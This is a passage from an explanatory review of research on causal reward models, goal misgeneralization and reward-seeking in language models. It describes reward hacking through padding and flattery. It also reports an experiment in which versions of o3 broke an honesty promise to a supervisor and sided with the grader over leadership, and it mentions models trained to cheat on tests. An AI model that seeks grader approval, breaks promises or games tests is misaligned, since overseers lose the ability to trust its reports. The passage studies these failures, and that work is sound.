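The search also needs access to levels that separate the goals. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into one of these, so it could not find any when the training mixture lacked them. When its edits could create such levels, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the mixture contained none. Moving the cheese without moving the corner is an intervention in the causal sense, so the designer's choice of edits can supply causal knowledge even though the agent's network has none.

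The method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy beforehand. But it does require a correct reward in rare levels, and designers must be able to train the agent in any level the method finds. A simulator makes that training possible for a maze.

### Whether anyone has varied causal structure alone

To isolate the effect of built-in causal structure on goals, researchers would have to give agents the same training data, change only the structure and then measure which goal each agent pursued. None of these studies did all three.

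de Haan and colleagues came closest to holding the data fixed, because every network learned from the same demonstrations. But their remedy also used new trial runs, and they measured reward. In reinforcement learning, it is harder to keep the data the same because the agent's actions determine what it sees next. Two agents can start with the same levels and soon have very different experiences, so a change in structure also changes the data.

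The Pong repair was perhaps the simplest structural change, since it only removed the opponent from what the policy could use. Wang and colleagues compared a learned causal graph with a wrong one. Both comparisons measured success at the task. The studies that measured goals more directly changed the random seed, the earlier goals or the levels, not the causal structure. The evidence that differences in training can change an agent's goal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that built-in causal structure can.

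## Does causal structure help reward models and language models?

No code defines a good answer the way CoinRun's code defines its reward, so developers of language models collect human judgements of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model with the reward model's scores as its reward. A designer can try to build causal structure into the reward model, so that its scores depend on what makes an answer good, not on features that merely tend to accompany good answers.

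### From human choices to a score

People read a prompt $x$ with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, and the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}} .$$

An answer that leads by 1 point should win 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximize

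$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\rm KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}),$$

where the second term penalizes it for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of comparisons, because thorough answers tend to be long. Length is easier to judge than thoroughness, so the reward model may learn to score length. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers. If people also tend to choose answers that agree with them, the language model can learn to flatter in the same way. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links such failures to the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues found in imitators, where a network predicts well in training by relying on the wrong cause.

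### Making scores independent of a chosen feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tried to remove the influence of a designer-chosen feature $Z$, such as length, on a reward model's scores. Ideally, an answer's score would stay the same if only $Z$ changed. Training for this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, but it is very hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing its content. They therefore require the scores to be statistically independent of $Z$, a weaker condition that any reward model that met the ideal would satisfy.

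For length, they sort the answers into bins and compare the distribution of scores in every pair of bins. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), looks for the function of the scores whose average differs most between two bins. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $p_m$ for the scores in bin $m$, training minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(p_m, p_{m'}).$$

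The first term rewards correct predictions of the human choices, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes scores that vary with length. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to the chosen and rejected answers.

In their experiment on flattery, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. A perfect reward model would give every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, so answers with the phrase would average 0.8 and answers without it 0.2. The unconditional penalty would therefore punish this model even though it ignores the phrase. Among the chosen answers alone, every score would be 1 with or without the phrase, so the conditional penalty would be zero.

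The results fit this reasoning. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of the test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. But this measure excludes prompts where the phrase appeared in 49 of the 50 answers, so the model could still use it often. The user in these prompts also always suggests the correct answer, so the experiment tests whether the model relies on a planted phrase, not whether it would agree with a user who is wrong.

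In another experiment, Wang and colleagues altered three sets of reviews so that every positive review in training was linked to one concept, such as food in the Yelp restaurant reviews. The language model then labeled reviews as positive or negative. The table gives its accuracy on reviews that mention a concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset. The number in brackets is the average size of the bias, which is 0 if mentioning the concept doesn't push the label in either direction.

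| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% (13.9) | 98% (3.8) | 99% (0.6) |
| IMDB films | 74% (18.2) | 88% (11.7) | 58% (6.2) |
| Amazon shoes | 67% (9.9) | 65% (2.3) | 82% (1.8) |

The conditional penalty reduced the bias most on all three datasets, but on the film reviews it also lowered accuracy to not much better than random guessing, which has no concept bias either. The method gives no way to tell beforehand which version will suit a new dataset.

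Wang and colleagues also report that their method trades off length and quality better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and that it reduces discrimination by gender, race and age on average. In every case they had to name the feature first, much as a person had to notice that the Pong agent was watching its opponent.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that names the causes of quality rather than the irrelevant features. It assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and a few causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It also assumes that this relation would stay the same if other people labelled the answers or another model wrote them, while correlations with length or formatting could change.

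Crome turns the assumption into training data in four steps:

1. A large language model lists the attributes that should matter for a question.
2. It rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those attributes while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. The reward model learns to treat them as a tie, with a probability of 0.5 for each.
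4. Of the new pairs, it keeps those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and adds them to the original comparisons.

Suppose the question is why the sky is blue, and the rewriting model replaces a correct explanation with the claim that the sky reflects the sea. If the correct answer is also longer, the reward model could still learn to score answers by length. But when the same two answers are paired with a question about baking bread, neither is useful, so the label is a tie even though one is still longer. Length alone can then no longer explain the labels.

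These pairs help the reward model distinguish between explanations that fit the original data equally well, just as a coin placed halfway along the level does for an agent. Crome is therefore partly an argument for varied data, and it uses its causal assumption to decide which variation to create.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, covering chat, safety and reasoning. Average accuracy rose by up to 5.4% over standard methods, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome was also more robust on reWordBench, which checks whether a reward model stays consistent when inputs are reworded. Training did not target any particular irrelevant feature, so this is better evidence of generalization than a test on a feature the designers had already penalized. They also used the reward model to pick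 the best of $N$ answers from a language model. Unusual answers with undeservedly high scores become more likely as $N$ grows, but Crome kept its advantage at larger $N$.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a score to the reward model's training signal that measures how well the prompt's intention can be predicted from the answer. This improved RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% over an ordinary reward model of the same size (9 billion parameters).

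Crome's gain over ordinary training comes from both a causal assumption and extra data written by a capable language model, and the main comparison does not separate their effects. The method also depends on that language model's list of the causes of answer quality. If the list includes a confident tone, Crome will train the reward model to value it.

### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

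Removing one irrelevant feature can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and produced it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against an existing reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They ran four random seeds for each of three values of $\lambda$.

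| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so the correction would have looked successful if only length and MMLU were checked. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

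Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not certain, but". Reward models tend to score the absence of such phrases as confidence. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the much larger loss of accuracy. Some of that loss may have come from cutting useful content, which is a simpler kind of damage than a shift from one bias to another.

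They expected flattery to be linked to length too. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, but flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal it

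Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers, but a language model in training writes new ones. A small invented example shows how training can change the answers. Suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence, neither of which affects quality. In the starting model's answers, length and confidence are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have correlation $\rho$. With $\beta = 1$, optimal training raises average confidence by $1+\rho$. If the designer removes length from the score, training raises average confidence by 1.

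| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting model | Rise in confidence, length rewarded | Rise in confidence, length removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (long answers hedge) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 (long answers assert) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The same correction doubles the rise in confidence in the first row and reduces it by a third in the last. A benchmark of fixed answers gives the same results in all three cases because it doesn't involve the starting model.

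Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of this. They constructed four starting models for which the same correction has different results. In one it succeeds, in another it succeeds but increases a different bias, in the third it replaces one bias with another, and in the fourth it lowers true quality without replacing the bias. Every score computed on the fixed answers is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each answer. The proof applies to RewardBench, among other benchmarks.

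They also retested a correction by Huang and co-workers, which subtracts the part of a score predicted by length. When answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. The correction also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points when one of the models was used to pick the best of several solutions to mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues' penalty also pools answers to different prompts, so it could leave the same kind of error.

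Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those five the drop appeared only in the retests. Another 12 reported that the trained model's answers improved, but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The other 13 did not measure the quality of the trained model's answers.

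Crome may be less prone to replacing one bias with another, because its unrelated-question pairs discourage reliance on irrelevant features in general. Its best-of-$N$ tests also use answers that the reward model itself selected, but higher accuracy on those tests would not rule out a rise in confidence or flattery. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training or selecting with at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and flattery together. Even that can only rule out substitution among the measured features. As with the rewards in CoinRun, human comparisons alone do not fully identify which features are causes, so a causal reward model needs that information from another source.

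### When the proxy is the grader's approval

Training on broad data avoids the need to list the causes of a good answer. With enough long bad answers and short good ones in training, longer answers stop earning more reward. The search for high-regret levels applies the same idea to agents. Both methods work only if the intended goal and the proxy earn different rewards in some training cases. Neither can rule out the proxy "do whatever the grader rewards", where the grader is whatever scores the model's output in training. A model that pursues the grader's approval, and correctly judges what the grader will approve, earns full reward in every training case, however varied the cases are.

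*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect this goal. Two copies of a model are each trained on synthetic documents about what the model's grader rewards and what another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If each copy then shifts towards what its documents say the grader rewards, the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. The method resembles changing an agent's coin variable without changing the image.

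Højmark and colleagues put the information into training documents because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with the leadership instead. They checked the method on models whose targets they already knew.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest but can complete the work only by breaking that promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completing the task.

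| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the late version mostly did the opposite of what it had learned the leadership wanted. It already broke the promise about 87% of the time before seeing any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

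The promise task is a single test, but 14 coding tests showed the same trend on average. In those tests, the documents described trivial preferences, such as users liking one way of writing a loop and the grader liking another. Later versions sided more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents contrasted the preferences of users and developers and did not mention a grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions absorbed all documents more readily.

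Training a model to cheat also strengthened the tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

Unlike most of the reinforcement-learning studies of causal structure, this one measured which goal a capable model follows, not only how well it performs. But it covers only one run of one company's model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

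### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Training on more varied tasks may even favor this proxy. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of when reinforcement learning selects for reasoning about reward, and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes this more likely. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training episodes evenly among different kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind gets 1,000 episodes of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 episodes if there are 1,000. The habit of working out what the grader wants can help in all 10,000 episodes either way, so variety weakens the narrower habits that compete with it without weakening it.

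In that model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first. Multiplying the diversity of training by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, later introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

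Trying to do what the user wants also works across environments. Variety should favour it over narrow habits for the same reason, so the argument does not by itself imply that reward-seeking will win. The two strategies get the same reward when the grader is always right, so the comparison depends on the grader's mistakes. If the grader accepts a false claim of success in 2% of episodes, a model that exploits this gets more reward in those episodes, and an honest model never makes up the difference elsewhere unless the reward-seeker misjudges the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that current models do make such misjudgements, but that further training usually reduces them.

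This limits the case for broad training without overturning it. Varied training can remove a proxy if following the proxy lowers the reward, as happened when CoinRun's coins were placed at random. But more variety can't expose a preference for the grade itself if the grading stays the same.

Causal reward models might help here indirectly. If a reward model scored only what makes answers good, bad answers would outscore good ones less often during training, and the language model would gain less from learning how the grader works. But the language model would still receive only the scores, so wherever the reward model was right, training would reward the objective of giving good answers and the objective of getting high scores equally. Wang and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues changed the reward model and measured biases and accuracy, not whether the language model tried to satisfy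 its grader rather than give good answers. Højmark and colleagues measured that, but the models they compared differed in how long they had trained or whether they had learned to cheat, not in the causal structure of their rewards.
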